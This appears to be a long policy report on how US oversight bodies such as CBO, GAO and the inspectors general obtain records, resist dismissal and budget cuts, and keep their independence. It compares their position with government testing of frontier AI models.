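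### The attempts to repeal the Affordable Care Act, 2017

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 extended health insurance to millions of people. In 2017 Republicans, who controlled both chambers and the White House, tried to repeal much of it. CBO assigns unusually many analysts to such bills because people's decisions about insurance are complicated. The table gives its estimates of how many more people would lack insurance in 2026 under the repeal proposals than under existing law.

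| Bill | Additional uninsured in 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First House bill, March | 24 million | Leaders cancelled the vote |
| Amended House bill, May | 23 million | Passed 217–213, before CBO had published this estimate |
| First Senate bill, June | 22 million | Leaders postponed the vote, and a later version failed |
| Repeal with a two-year delay, July | 32 million | Failed 45–55 |
| Narrow "skinny" repeal, July | 16 million | Failed 49–51 |

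CBO expected these bills to reduce the deficit, so the budget limits did not block them. Its coverage estimates had no procedural force, but they damaged the bills because newspapers printed them and voters understood them. Senator Susan Collins cited CBO's analysis when she announced that she would oppose the June bill. In September, Senator John McCain refused to support one last attempt, partly because CBO could not finish a full estimate in time.

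This qualifies the lesson of the state and local estimates, because a finding that binds nobody can still affect a decision if the public cares about it and the vote is close. The House vote in May is evidence on the other side, since 217 members voted for the bill without an up-to-date estimate. The scores also weren't the only reason repeal failed in the Senate. Several Republican governors opposed the bills, and McCain's main objection in July was to the way his party's leaders had written them.

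### The reconciliation law of 2025

Reconciliation is a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. The Congressional Research Service's *Budget Reconciliation Measures Enacted into Law Since 1980* (2025) describes its main purpose as bringing taxes and spending into line with the budget resolution. Committees have to stay within the resolution's instructions. Under the Byrd rule, a senator can also object to provisions that would increase deficits in years beyond those the resolution covers. Scores usually determine whether a committee has followed its instructions and whether a provision would increase those later deficits.

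In 2025 Republicans used reconciliation to extend the tax cuts of 2017, many of which were due to expire at the end of that year. CBO's usual baseline follows current law, under which those cuts would expire, so extending them counted as a cost. On that basis, CBO estimated that the House's bill would add $2.4 trillion to deficits over 2025–2034, or $3.0 trillion with interest, according to American Action Forum's *CBO's Score of the House-passed One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. The Senate's version cost more. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), which campaigns for lower deficits, put it at roughly $4 trillion with interest on its *House of Representatives* page.

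The Senate also wanted to make many of the tax cuts permanent. Under the usual baseline, that would have raised deficits after 2034 and violated the Byrd rule. Lindsey Graham, the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, therefore used a "current policy" baseline, which assumed that the 2017 tax cuts would continue whatever Congress did, so extending them counted as costing nothing. He relied on section 312 of the Budget Act, under which the committee's own estimates determine whether a bill complies. CBO calculated the effect of the Senate's bill under both baselines.

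| Baseline | Assumption about the 2017 tax cuts | Effect on deficits, 2025–2034, without interest |
|---|---|---|
| Current law | They expire on schedule | Increase of $3.3 trillion |
| Current policy | They continue | Decrease of $0.5 trillion |

Changing only the baseline moved the result by about $3.8 trillion. Democrats objected, and on 30 June the Senate voted 53–47 to accept Graham's approach. It passed the bill the next day by 51–50, with the Vice President breaking the tie.

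Supporters of the current-policy baseline pointed out that most taxpayers would notice no change if the old rates continued, and that CBO's baseline already assumes some large spending programmes will continue after their legal authority runs out. But Congress had written the expiry dates into the 2017 law partly to keep that law's official cost down. Counting the extension as free meant that the later years of the tax cuts never appeared as a cost in either bill.

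CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Public Law 119-21* (2025) puts the cost of the enacted law at $3.4 trillion. For this estimate, CBO went back to its own January 2025 baseline and used JCT's figures for the tax provisions. Congress had a competent, independent estimate both before and after the vote. The majority knew the number and decided not to be bound by it, and better data or staff at CBO could not have prevented that.

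In a precedent of sorts, the Budget Committees had by 1990 stopped using CBO's economic forecasts for their resolutions and adopted the administration's. The 1990 profile suggests this was probably partly because CBO's more pessimistic assumptions made the deficit target harder to meet.

### Accuracy, and the complaint that scores decide too much

CBO compares its projections with what later happened and publishes the results. In June 2024 it projected the budget for fiscal year 2025. Its review, CBO (2026), found that the projection had underestimated revenue by 6 per cent and spending by 2 per cent, and had overestimated the deficit by 0.7 per cent of GDP. Without customs duties, the errors fall to 4 per cent for revenue and 0.3 per cent of GDP for the deficit. The President raised tariffs sharply in 2025, and a projection that assumed existing tariff policy could hardly have included the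 increase.

These are respectable results for a forecast made over a year before the period ended, but they test the baseline for a single year. The score of a particular bill is much harder to check, because once a law is in force, nobody can observe what the budget would have been without it. CBO reviews old cost estimates when it can, but it often lacks the data.

Critics say such uncertain numbers have too much power. Brady (2018) wrote in *Watching the Watcher* that bills "routinely rise or fall" on CBO's score and complained about odd assumptions, inaccurate estimates and a lack of transparency. The newsletter libertylensecon noted in *A Good Start* that CBO had posted just six models on the code-sharing site GitHub in five years. House members pressed Swagel about an independent audit at a hearing in November 2025, according to the House Budget Committee's *Top Moments* (2025).

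The complaint about secrecy had some merit, and CBO has since addressed it in part by publishing code and data. By March 2026 its website linked to 24 collections on GitHub. Outsiders still cannot reproduce every estimate, partly because some of the data are confidential and partly because estimates also depend on analysts' judgement, which the code does not capture.

Holtz-Eakin answered the complaint about CBO's power by saying that members often find the office convenient to blame. Leaders, he said, claim to be waiting for a score when they are short of votes. He also remembered Newt Gingrich, the former Speaker, praising his work in person and then calling for CBO's abolition in the next morning's *Washington Post*. Joyce replies that CBO concentrates on costs because Congress told it to, and that members should treat the budgetary effect as one consideration among several. He also thinks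 CBO should publish more about the uncertainty around its figures, which would make it harder to treat them as exact.

The three cases give the critics only modest support. The Clinton plan had many other problems, the House voted for repeal in 2017 without waiting for the final score, and the Senate in 2025 chose another baseline. But all three were major bills backed by a President. If scores have too much influence, it is probably on smaller proposals, which a sponsor may well drop after seeing a preliminary estimate, before introducing a bill. CBO keeps those estimates confidential, so no one outside can count how often this happens.

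### What CBO can do without the overseen party

CBO bases its estimates largely on government statistics, tax and benefit records, published research and the text of the bill. When an agency is slow or a legal change cuts off a source, as with student aid, the estimate gets worse, but analysts can still make one by using public surveys and older records or by asking someone else. This is one reason an agency gains relatively little by refusing to cooperate.

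A government tester of frontier AI has far fewer alternative sources of information. Before release, the model exists only on computers that the developer controls, and nobody else has a copy or a record of how it behaves. Published research and tests of earlier models can suggest what to look for but cannot establish what the new model does. CBO's closest parallel is the information that drug companies volunteered in 2003. CBO had no other way to learn what was in their laboratories, but it could have estimated the cost of the drug benefit without that information, though less well.

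## Legal rights to records: the GAO and inspectors general

Unlike CBO, GAO can sue for records. It appears to have done so only once, in 2002, against Vice President Dick Cheney, and it lost before the judge considered whether it was entitled to the records.

### From written request to lawsuit

The Comptroller General heads GAO. Under section 716 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Availability of information and inspection of records*, every agency must give the Comptroller General the information he or she requires about its duties, powers, activities, organisation and finances. The law sets no fixed deadline for an ordinary request, but if a record does not arrive "within a reasonable time", the Comptroller General can start a formal procedure.

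1. He writes to the head of the agency, giving his legal authority and his reason for wanting the record.
2. The agency head has 20 days to respond, and must describe any record withheld and explain why.
3. If GAO has not been able to inspect the record by then, he may send a report on the refusal to the President, the director of OMB, the Attorney General, the agency head and Congress.
4. After another 20 days he may sue in the federal district court in Washington, which can order the agency head to produce the record and punish disobedience as contempt.

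At least 40 days therefore pass between the formal letter and the lawsuit, and the case itself may take much longer.

During the second 20 days, the President or the director of OMB can block the suit by certifying both that the record falls under the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for internal deliberations or its exemption for law enforcement, and that disclosure could reasonably be expected to "impair substantially the operations of the Government". Neither may delegate the decision, and whoever makes it must explain it fully to GAO and Congress. GAO also cannot sue over activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or over records that another statute specifically withholds from it.

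These exceptions stop GAO from suing, but their wording doesn't cancel the agency's duty to provide the information. GAO can also sue only for records, so it has no remedy if officials refuse to talk. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* reports that when GAO studied a senator's 11-month hold on military promotions, none of the 12 generals, admirals and civilian leaders it approached would speak to it.

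The threat of a lawsuit has sometimes been enough to get GAO the records it sought. The Congressional Research Service's *Walker v. Cheney* describes how GAO sent formal demands to three bodies in November 2000 for records on the approval of UN peacekeeping operations. The State Department negotiated and gave reasonable access. The Defense Department reached an agreement after GAO filed its report on the refusal. The National Security Council, which advises the President, refused, and OMB's director then issued a certification that prevented GAO from suing.

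### Walker v. Cheney

In January 2001 President George W. Bush created a task force on energy policy, chaired by Vice President Dick Cheney. Two Democratic congressmen, John Dingell and Henry Waxman, understood that it had held private meetings with outsiders, including political donors, and asked GAO to investigate. GAO sent its first questions to Cheney's lawyer on 8 May. The task force published its recommendations eight days later, so GAO could at best help Congress respond to a finished plan.

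GAO first asked for minutes, notes and any material the outsiders had presented. The Comptroller General, David Walker, dropped those requests in the summer of 2001. He still asked who had attended the meetings, whom Cheney and the staff had met to gather information, how they had chosen whom to invite, and what it had all cost. Cheney's office supplied some expense records and eventually the names of six staff members. It argued that GAO had no authority to investigate the task force and that the inquiry would interfere unconstitutionally with the executive branch.

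Walker made his formal demand on 18 July 2001 and reported the refusal on 17 August. Neither Bush nor the director of OMB issued a certification. Walker put off suing for some months after the attacks of 11 September, then filed suit on 22 February 2002.

On 9 December Judge John Bates dismissed the case because Walker lacked standing, the right to bring a dispute before a court. Under the Constitution, a plaintiff in a federal court must have suffered a concrete injury of his own. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Walker v. Cheney*, Bates considered three possible injuries and rejected them all:

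- Walker had no personal stake, because if he retired the claim would pass to his successor.
- His office had no separate injury, because the Comptroller General acts as an agent of Congress.
- Congress's own interest in being better informed was too vague. The Supreme Court had rejected a similar claim in *Raines v. Byrd*, where six members of Congress said that a new law had weakened the legislature.

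Bates acknowledged earlier cases suggesting that a chamber or committee of Congress could sue for information it was entitled to. But he found that no committee had asked for these records or issued a subpoena (an order to produce evidence), and that Congress had not expressly authorised the suit.

GAO (2003) replied that the judge had got an important fact wrong, because the chairmen of two full Senate committees and two subcommittees had asked GAO to pursue the inquiry on their committees' behalf. The judge had seen their letter but noted that the senators had not signed it as chairmen or used committee letterhead. A formal vote by one committee would have removed this objection, though perhaps not the others.

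GAO believed the decision was wrong but did not appeal. It expected an appeal to take several years and a good deal of money, and private litigants were already seeking much of the same information. It also pointed out that Bates had not ruled on its right to the records, so agencies still had to provide them. GAO had something to lose as well, because an appeals court could have turned one judge's opinion into a binding precedent. (The private litigants did not fare much better against Cheney. An appeals court ordered the dismissal of their main suit in 2005.)

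In its *Statement of Barbara Comstock, Director of Public Affairs* (2003), the Department of Justice welcomed the outcome and argued that such suits would interfere with the President's ability to form policy. That concern is reasonable for records of what advisers said, but weaker for the names, dates and costs that made up most of what GAO still wanted by the time it sued.

GAO published its report on the task force in August 2003, more than two years after it first asked questions. Walker said in GAO's statement that the refusal had "substantially limited our analysis". The Congressional Research Service warned that if courts applied the same reasoning to ordinary agencies, GAO could lose the ability to enforce section 716 against the executive, and with it the bargaining power it had used in 2000.

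GAO then limited when it would sue. A statement in Congress, available on govinfo, quotes Walker as saying that GAO would need the support of at least one full committee before suing over records again. The majority party controls the committees, so this condition is hardest to meet when the President's party controls Congress.

### What Congress changed in 2017

The U.S. *GAO Access and Oversight Act of 2017* authorises the Comptroller General to obtain the agency records he needs, "including through the bringing of civil actions". It also requires courts to treat that authorisation as in force until Congress repeals it. In the Congressional Record (2017), Representative Clay said the bill would explicitly give GAO standing to sue.

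The new wording probably does only part of that. It answers Bates's doubt that a general law from 1980 showed that the Congress of 2002 wanted this suit. But the Constitution requires a concrete injury, and Congress cannot remove that requirement by statute. If GAO sues again, a judge could still decide that the harm to Congress is too general.

The Act was more definite about one database, the National Directory of New Hires, which holds wage and employment records. GAO wanted it for checking payments under programmes that depend on people's income, and a senator complained in the Congressional Record that GAO had been seeking access for years. The Act states that nothing in the Social Security Act limits GAO's right to records. An agency can argue at length about how a general right to records fits with a particular secrecy law, but it has much less room to argue if Congress has named that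 law.

### Refusals since 2025

Agencies resisted GAO under earlier presidents too. In 2024, according to NOTUS, GAO complained that President Biden's Education Department regularly delayed giving it information, and GAO had to ask members of Congress to intervene. Resistance has been more widespread and more open since President Trump returned to office in January 2025.

In April 2025, then Comptroller General Gene Dodaro told senators that GAO had 39 inquiries under way into money the administration might be withholding unlawfully. Only three agencies had provided what GAO needed. Dodaro named OMB and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) as unresponsive, according to Senator Murray's office (*In response to questioning by Sen. Murray, top watchdog says it's opened*). The EPA told The Hill that it was unaware of this, and later that Dodaro had been talking about the previous administration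 (*White House budget office ‘has not been responsive’ to probes*).

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would not meet GAO or answer its questions about plans to dismiss most of the bureau's staff, although GAO asked for comments at least five times between May and September 2025. The bureau's chief legal officer then called GAO's report biased and incomplete but would not correct anything in it, according to American Banker's *CFPB blocks GAO investigators in layoff report*. GAO had based the report on public court filings, official notices and press releases.

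Several other refusals concerned the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a temporary organisation that Trump set up to cut and reorganise federal agencies. GAO wanted to know what DOGE staff could see in government computer systems. In one review, GAO's lawyer offered the health department several ways to protect confidential information. The department's lawyer replied within about two hours that the department's position had not changed and that it would like to close the review, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Daily Herald.

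In August 2026 GAO reported that it could not tell whether all DOGE staff had received ethics training or filed financial disclosures. The Executive Office of the President did not supply the records, and ten of the 25 agencies GAO approached supplied theirs too late or not at all, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Says Missing Records Obscure DOGE Ethics, Disclosure Compliance*.

A second report followed in September, after an 18-month audit of six agencies. FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* reports that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems at four of the agencies, but GAO could not establish how much access. The other two did not identify the systems. Two agencies told GAO they had found no security or privacy incidents involving the teams. MeriTalk reports that GAO could not check this because the agencies would not let it see the systems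 that log incidents and user activity, which left it as dependent on them for this information as the members of Congress it works for.

The agencies gave different reasons for refusing. The general counsel of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration said that GAO had no authority to audit at the request of a ranking member, the senior member of a committee's minority party. The law provides for requests from committees, but it also directs the Comptroller General to evaluate programmes on his own initiative, so GAO could adopt a minority member's request as its own. Other agencies cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information. Section 716 has no general exception for either, although the President or OMB's director might be able to certify some of these records. GAO says none of these reasons limits its right to the information. No court has ruled on that, and GAO does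 not appear to have sued over any of these refusals.

It is unclear how widespread the problem is, and GAO does not count how many of its reviews run into refusals. At a staff meeting in May 2026, GAO's leaders spoke of "significant access issues" and named OMB, the departments of Housing, Commerce and Education, and the Small Business Administration. But GAO's general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, told NOTUS that "for most of our work, we're getting what we need". Some reviews of DOGE succeeded. Preliminary findings in GAO's *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026) showed that one DOGE employee had access to three of the systems the Treasury uses to pay the government's bills.

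GAO's leaders have told staff to consider narrowing their requests, to track deadlines, and to involve supervisors or members of Congress when an agency does not respond. These steps are sensible but slow, and an agency that expects no lawsuit can delay its response. Analysts complained that the delays made each review more expensive.

This may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress, according to Talking Points Memo's *Dems Warn Trump Is Trying To ‘Ram Through’ His Ally*. Committee chairmen could then give GAO the backing that Walker required. The Comptroller General would still decide whether to sue, and Trump's nominee for the post, Eric Ueland, is a deputy director of OMB. At his confirmation hearing in November, a Democratic senator asked how Congress could trust him with GAO when OMB was refusing to cooperate with it, according to FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t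 be a White House ‘lackey’*.

### Inspectors general and the word "all"

Poor internal procedures can delay access to records, as open defiance can. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) examined why the Defense Department took so long to give GAO highly sensitive information. Staff needed internal approvals before they could release it, but the department had no transparent process for such requests and gave the people handling them inconsistent guidance. The inspector general found that the resulting delays had hampered GAO's work for Congress.

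An inspector general works inside an agency and so is well placed to find out what it is doing. Congress created most of these offices under the Inspector General Act of 1978. The agency's head has general supervision over the inspector general but usually cannot stop an audit or investigation. Twice a year the inspector general reports to the head, who must send the report to Congress within 30 days and may add comments but not change it. If the inspector general reports an especially serious problem, the head must send that report to Congress within seven days.

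The 1978 Act gave inspectors general access to "all records" available to their agency that relate to its programmes and operations. They can also subpoena documents from outsiders, but not from federal agencies. If the agency itself refuses, the inspector general complains to its head and tells Congress, but the Act gives no right to sue. An inspector general therefore has much easier initial access to records than GAO does, but even less recourse if the agency's head supports a refusal.

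In 2010 the Federal Bureau of Investigation, part of the Justice Department, began to withhold some records from the department's inspector general. It argued that his legal right to "all" records was limited by laws that restrict who may see wiretap evidence, grand jury testimony and certain credit information. The department's leaders usually gave permission in the end, one review at a time. The inspector general, Michael Horowitz, objected that he should not need permission from the people he was investigating. In 2014, 47 inspectors general signed a letter to Congress complaining of obstacles at the Justice Department and elsewhere.

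Congress first tried to solve the problem by forbidding the Justice Department to spend money on denying its inspector general timely access to records. In July 2015 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch in practice, concluded that neither the spending ban nor the general words "all records" overrode specific secrecy laws. Under the opinion, the department could still give its inspector general records protected by those laws for many reviews, particularly those that helped its leaders supervise law enforcement, but not for every review.

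That is a respectable way to read statutes, since courts often prefer a specific rule to a general one. But it let the department's own lawyers decide which reviews qualified. The disputed material was also what an outsider would most want to see when reviewing wiretaps or grand jury investigations.

The Inspector General Empowerment Act of December 2016 reversed the presumption by giving inspectors general access to their agency's records despite any other law, unless that law expressly mentions inspectors general and limits their access. Secrecy laws that do not mention them, like the three in this dispute, no longer block access. Inspectors general outside the Justice Department still need the Attorney General's approval to see grand jury material. The heads of a few departments, including Defense, can also stop an inquiry on national security grounds, provided Congress receives an explanation.

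The Act settled what the law means, but an inspector general still has to insist that agencies follow it. That takes some independence from the President, who can remove inspectors general. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025.

### Records held by AI developers

Both bodies examine the government, so their powers over private companies mostly depend on a link to a federal programme. For frontier AI, the obvious starting point is the government's own files. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so GAO and the department's inspector general both have a right to its records, including its agreements with developers and the test results it holds. Promising a developer confidentiality would not defeat that right, because the exceptions in section 716 depend on statutes and presidential decisions, not on contracts. GAO must keep such records as confidential as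 the agency does. But GAO's leaders named Commerce among the uncooperative departments, and tests done for the intelligence agencies might fall under the exception for foreign intelligence.

GAO can subpoena a company, but only for records it already has a right to see "by law or by agreement" with that company. Procurement law generally gives GAO a right to see records that relate directly to a negotiated federal contract, if the contract is large enough. Several AI developers have sold their models to federal agencies, so GAO might be able to obtain records of what a developer charged and delivered, but not its safety tests on a model the government never bought.

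The words "by agreement" could matter more for AI than they have so far. If a developer promised GAO access to its safety records, GAO could apparently enforce the promise with a subpoena and then in court, which would give it something close to a legal right to the records. The ruling against Walker should not prevent this. The Congressional Research Service thought the ruling unlikely to affect disputes over private records, because they are not conflicts between Congress and the President. The accord of September 2026 probably does not give GAO such a right, because the companies made their promises to the White House.

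An inspector general's subpoena goes further because it does not require an existing right of access. It covers documents and data that the inspector general needs for his work, in any medium, and a court can enforce it. The Commerce Department's inspector general could use one to find out whether a developer had given CAISI's testers complete information, but not to supervise the AI industry. In 1993 an appeals court refused to enforce a subpoena against the railway company Burlington Northern because the inspector general was doing routine tax-compliance audits, which were a job for the agencies that ran the programmes.

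The table applies these rules to records and access an overseer might want. Nobody appears to have tested most of them on an AI developer.

| What the overseer wants | GAO | Inspector general |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI's test results and agreements | Legal right, with a doubtful remedy if Commerce refuses | Legal right for Commerce's inspector general, but no lawsuit if the department refuses |
| Developer's records of a federal contract | Usually, by subpoena if necessary | Yes, by subpoena |
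| Developer's own safety tests, with no link to a federal programme | Only if the developer agrees | Only if the developer agrees |
| Interviews with the developer's staff | Generally only if they agree | Generally only if they agree, though the Defense Department's inspector general can compel testimony |
| Use of an unreleased model for new tests | Only if the developer agrees | Doubtful, because the subpoena power is for existing documents and data |

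A developer's own safety tests matter most for decisions about training and use inside the company, where the government may have no programme to audit. Congress could extend GAO's reach without creating a new regulator, as it did during the Covid-19 pandemic. A provision in the U.S. Code's *General Duties and Powers* let GAO see and copy records on federal pandemic aid and interview the recipients, including private companies. Congress could attach the same condition to federal contracts for AI, though a developer could avoid it by turning those contracts down.

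## Protection against dismissal, budget cuts and abolition

On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including those of all but two cabinet departments. Each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. They also lost their right to see their agencies' records, a right Congress had strengthened in 2016.

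A threat of dismissal can also change what staff report. An analyst who expects to lose her job over a finding may keep quiet even if the overseen party offers her nothing for her silence.

GAO, CBO and the inspectors general have very different protection.

| | GAO | CBO | Inspectors general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head | The President, with the Senate's consent, after a commission of ten members of Congress recommends at least three people | The Speaker of the House and the President pro tempore of the Senate, after hearing from the Budget Committees | The President, with the Senate's consent, or at many smaller agencies the agency's own leadership |
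| Term | 15 years, once only | Four years, renewable | None fixed |
| Removal | Impeachment, or a joint resolution for one of a few causes such as neglect of duty | A resolution of either chamber, without any stated cause | At any time by whoever appoints, who must first give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons |
| Who sets the budget | Congress | Congress | Congress, but the request passes through the agency and OMB, and OMB releases the money |
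| Who may publish | GAO, though a member who requested a report can delay it by up to 30 days | CBO, which keeps figures for unpublished drafts confidential | The inspector general, who must post reports online except for material that the law keeps secret |

The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, has the strongest protection. Removal by joint resolution requires the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto, so neither Congress nor the President can easily remove a Comptroller General alone. David Walker told Marketplace in *Here's why you should care who leads the Government Accountability Office* (2026) that Congress had never removed one. CBO's director has almost no formal protection against Congress, but the President has no say in the director's removal. Inspectors general have to rely on a rule requiring notice of removal.

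### The notice rule in court

When Trump removed inspectors general in 2020, he told Congress little more than that he had lost confidence in them. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring detailed reasons specific to each case. The January 2025 emails dismissing inspectors general contained no such reasons, and Trump had not given Congress the required 30 days' notice.

Eight of the 17 dismissed inspectors general sued in February 2025. On 24 September Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the President had broken the Inspector General Act, adding "That much is obvious" (The Washington Times, 2025). She called the arguments for reinstatement "compelling" but would not order it, according to FedManager's *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General*. She reasoned that Trump could give proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days after they returned, and that losing 30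 days' work was not the irreparable harm an injunction requires. According to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025), she would reach this result "even if" the Act is compatible with the President's constitutional powers.

The statute was weak because it required the President to explain a dismissal but did not limit the reasons he could give. The judge could therefore measure the inspectors' loss as one month in office. Congress, which was not a plaintiff, probably suffered greater harm, because with notice its members could have asked which inquiries the inspectors had under way and tried to change the President's mind.

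By November 2025 the President had dismissed or replaced more than 20 inspectors general. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* still listed the lawsuit as ongoing in August 2026, about 19 months after the dismissal emails. A ruling for the plaintiffs might still award them back pay or set a clearer precedent, but it would come too late for the audits they had been running.

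### Money that had already been appropriated

The inspectors general share the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, which trains their staff, sets standards and hosts websites. On 26 September 2025 the administration told the council that OMB would not release the council's funding for the fiscal year starting in October. OMB normally releases appropriated funds in instalments, a step called apportionment. A spokesperson said inspectors general had become "corrupt" and "partisan" and that some had "lied to the public", according to MeriTalk's *Trump administration halts funding for federal watchdog council*.

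Little of this money was new spending. The council had asked for $22.5 million for the year, only $1.85 million of it from a direct appropriation, according to CIGIE's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*. Nearly all the rest came from contributions by 72 inspector general offices. Garcia and Raskin (2025), two senior House Democrats, put the amount withheld at $28 million or more, including sums the offices had already paid in.

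The council's site and those of dozens of inspectors general went offline. Inspectors general have a duty to publish, but in practice they relied on a web service that OMB could shut down by failing to act. They could still send reports to Congress, but journalists and the public lost the usual way of finding them.

Two Republican senators, Collins and Grassley (2025), asked OMB to explain and reverse the decision, and Democrats made similar demands. In November OMB released nearly $4.3 million to last until 30 January 2026, a little over two months' worth of the budget the council had requested, according to Nextgov's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it* (2025). Political pressure from the President's own party temporarily restored some funding within two months, faster than the courts managed to get a result for the dismissed inspectors.

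### What the Supreme Court now allows

Congress might try to protect inspectors general from dismissal by letting the President remove them only for serious misconduct, but the Supreme Court made that much riskier in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on 29 June 2026. The Court held that Congress cannot limit the President to removing members of the Federal Trade Commission "for cause". The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent on which many independent agencies relied. The law firm Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* says the holding covers the heads of agencies that exercise executive power.

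The Court has kept some limits. It voted 5–4 to let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, stay in her job while she fights her dismissal in the lower courts, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). *Slaughter* also did not concern a rule that requires only notice and reasons, but an administration could now argue with more confidence that even a 30-day wait interferes with the President's power.

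GAO and CBO are safer because they belong to the legislative branch, but this limits the powers they can hold. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that let the Comptroller General decide on automatic spending cuts. The Court reasoned that because Congress can remove the Comptroller General, it cannot also give him executive powers. Together, the two decisions limit how Congress could set up an American AI testing office. If Congress gave an executive agency the power to block the release of a model, it could probably not stop the President from dismissing that agency's head. Congress could protect an office within the legislative branch from the President, but that office could only investigate and advise.

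An appeals court has since approved a limited form of protection against dismissal. Congress had barred anyone from dismissing the director of Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster, without the approval of a separate advisory board. Officials tried to remove the director anyway. In *Abramowitz v. Lake*, Pillard (2026), writing for a unanimous panel on 10 November, upheld an order that stopped them and found the approval requirement constitutional. The court reasoned that the President keeps control because he can remove the board's members.

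In this case that power worked against Trump. According to RedState's *You're Fired! Not So Fast, Says DC Circuit in Voice of America* (2026), he had removed six of the board's seven members in January 2025 and left their seats empty, so no working board could approve the dismissal. A President willing to wait could appoint a compliant board, but the Senate would first have to confirm its members, which would give Congress more warning than the inspectors general had. The Supreme Court may yet take a different view of the arrangement.

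### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because it wanted its own advice on subjects such as supersonic aircraft and missile defence. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, chose the director and approved the studies. OTA had about 140 permanent staff, relied heavily on outside specialists, and cost about $22 million in its last year. It produced around 750 reports. One found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and another warned in 1988 that software for a proposed missile defence might fail in its first wartime use.

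Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections and promised to shrink government. They argued that Congress should cut its own budget first, that OTA's reports often arrived too late to be useful, and that other bodies could do its work. Closing OTA would save little, since it accounted for only about 1 per cent of Congress's own spending. The complaint about lateness was fairer, because a major study could take two years and a committee might have settled its bill by then.

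The Contrarian's *The Senate Cannot Allow Partisanship at the GAO* offers another explanation, that OTA's facts conflicted with the new majority's ideology. Some Republicans had resented its work on missile defence, but a few defended the office, and the House voted in June 1995 to keep a smaller version of it. The Senate did not agree, and the final bill paid only for closing OTA, which stopped work on 29 September. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so reopening the office would require only an appropriation. The House tried to provide one in 2019, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate.

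OTA's balanced board protected it against accusations of serving one party, but not against a majority that did not think it needed the office. Congress also did not depend on OTA for any regular task. If CBO closed, committees would have no official figures for enforcing their budget limits, but Congress could pass bills without a technology assessment.

GAO gradually took over some of OTA's work. It tried out technology assessments in 2002 and set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in 2019. The team writes long assessments, including several on AI, and two-page briefings for members with less time. It also audits federal science programmes, which OTA did not do. The staff chart in GAO (2025) shows the team as one of GAO's main divisions, alongside a chief scientist and an innovation lab.

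GAO's team has therefore partly restored OTA's expertise, after a gap of more than two decades, but without OTA's congressional board. The twelve members of Congress on that board had a personal stake in the choice of studies, while GAO's team reports to the Comptroller General. Being part of a larger office makes the team harder for Congress to abolish by deleting one budget line, but also exposes it to whatever happens to GAO.

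### Hungary's Fiscal Council

Hungary is a more drastic case. In 2008, during a financial crisis, its parliament created a Fiscal Council to make independent forecasts and estimate the cost of bills. The council had three members with nine-year terms and a staff of about 30. Its first chairman, George Kopits, was a former International Monetary Fund official.

In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament. The council criticised the new government's 2011 budget, including its optimistic assumptions and lack of transparency. Parliament then cut off the money for the council's staff and changed its membership. From 2011 the council had no analytic office of its own, and its members were the governor of the central bank, the head of the State Audit Office and a chairman appointed by the President of the Republic.

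Under the new constitution, in force from 2012, parliament cannot adopt a budget without this council's consent, a power the old council never had. Consent depends on whether the budget obeys a limit on public debt. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the council gained formal authority just after it had lost its means of exercising real authority. Its members could borrow analysts from the central bank and the audit office, but they could no longer produce the independent costings that had annoyed the government.

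Nine-year terms did not protect the members of Hungary's Fiscal Council, because the same parliamentary majority that wanted the council gone could rewrite the law that guaranteed those terms. Hungary's parliament has a single chamber, and after 2010 the government's supporters had enough votes to change the constitution as well. Parliament was supposed to oversee the government, but in practice the same people controlled both.

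### The attempt to halve GAO's budget

In its fiscal year 2026 bill, the House Appropriations Committee proposed about $415 million for GAO, down from about $812 million the year before. GAO had by then begun to find that the administration was unlawfully withholding money. By the time OMB's director, Russell Vought, commented on the proposed cut, GAO had repeatedly found that his office was breaking the law. RedState's *Schumer Melts Down After Trump Ignores Democrats, Makes Long-Awaited Move* (2026) quotes him as writing that GAO "has become hyper partisan" and that Congress had tried to cut its spending for that reason.

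The Senate, which also had a Republican majority, did not adopt the cut. The law that ended the government shutdown in November 2025 gave GAO roughly the same amount as before. Because prices and salaries were rising, this still slightly reduced what GAO could do.

Smaller cuts have done more damage over time. The Congress that closed OTA also cut GAO's budget by about a quarter over two years. The Contrarian puts GAO's staff at about 5,500 in 1980 and 3,200 now, though WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'* puts the current figure at nearly 3,000. Better technology may explain some of the decline, but GAO also has a much larger government to audit.

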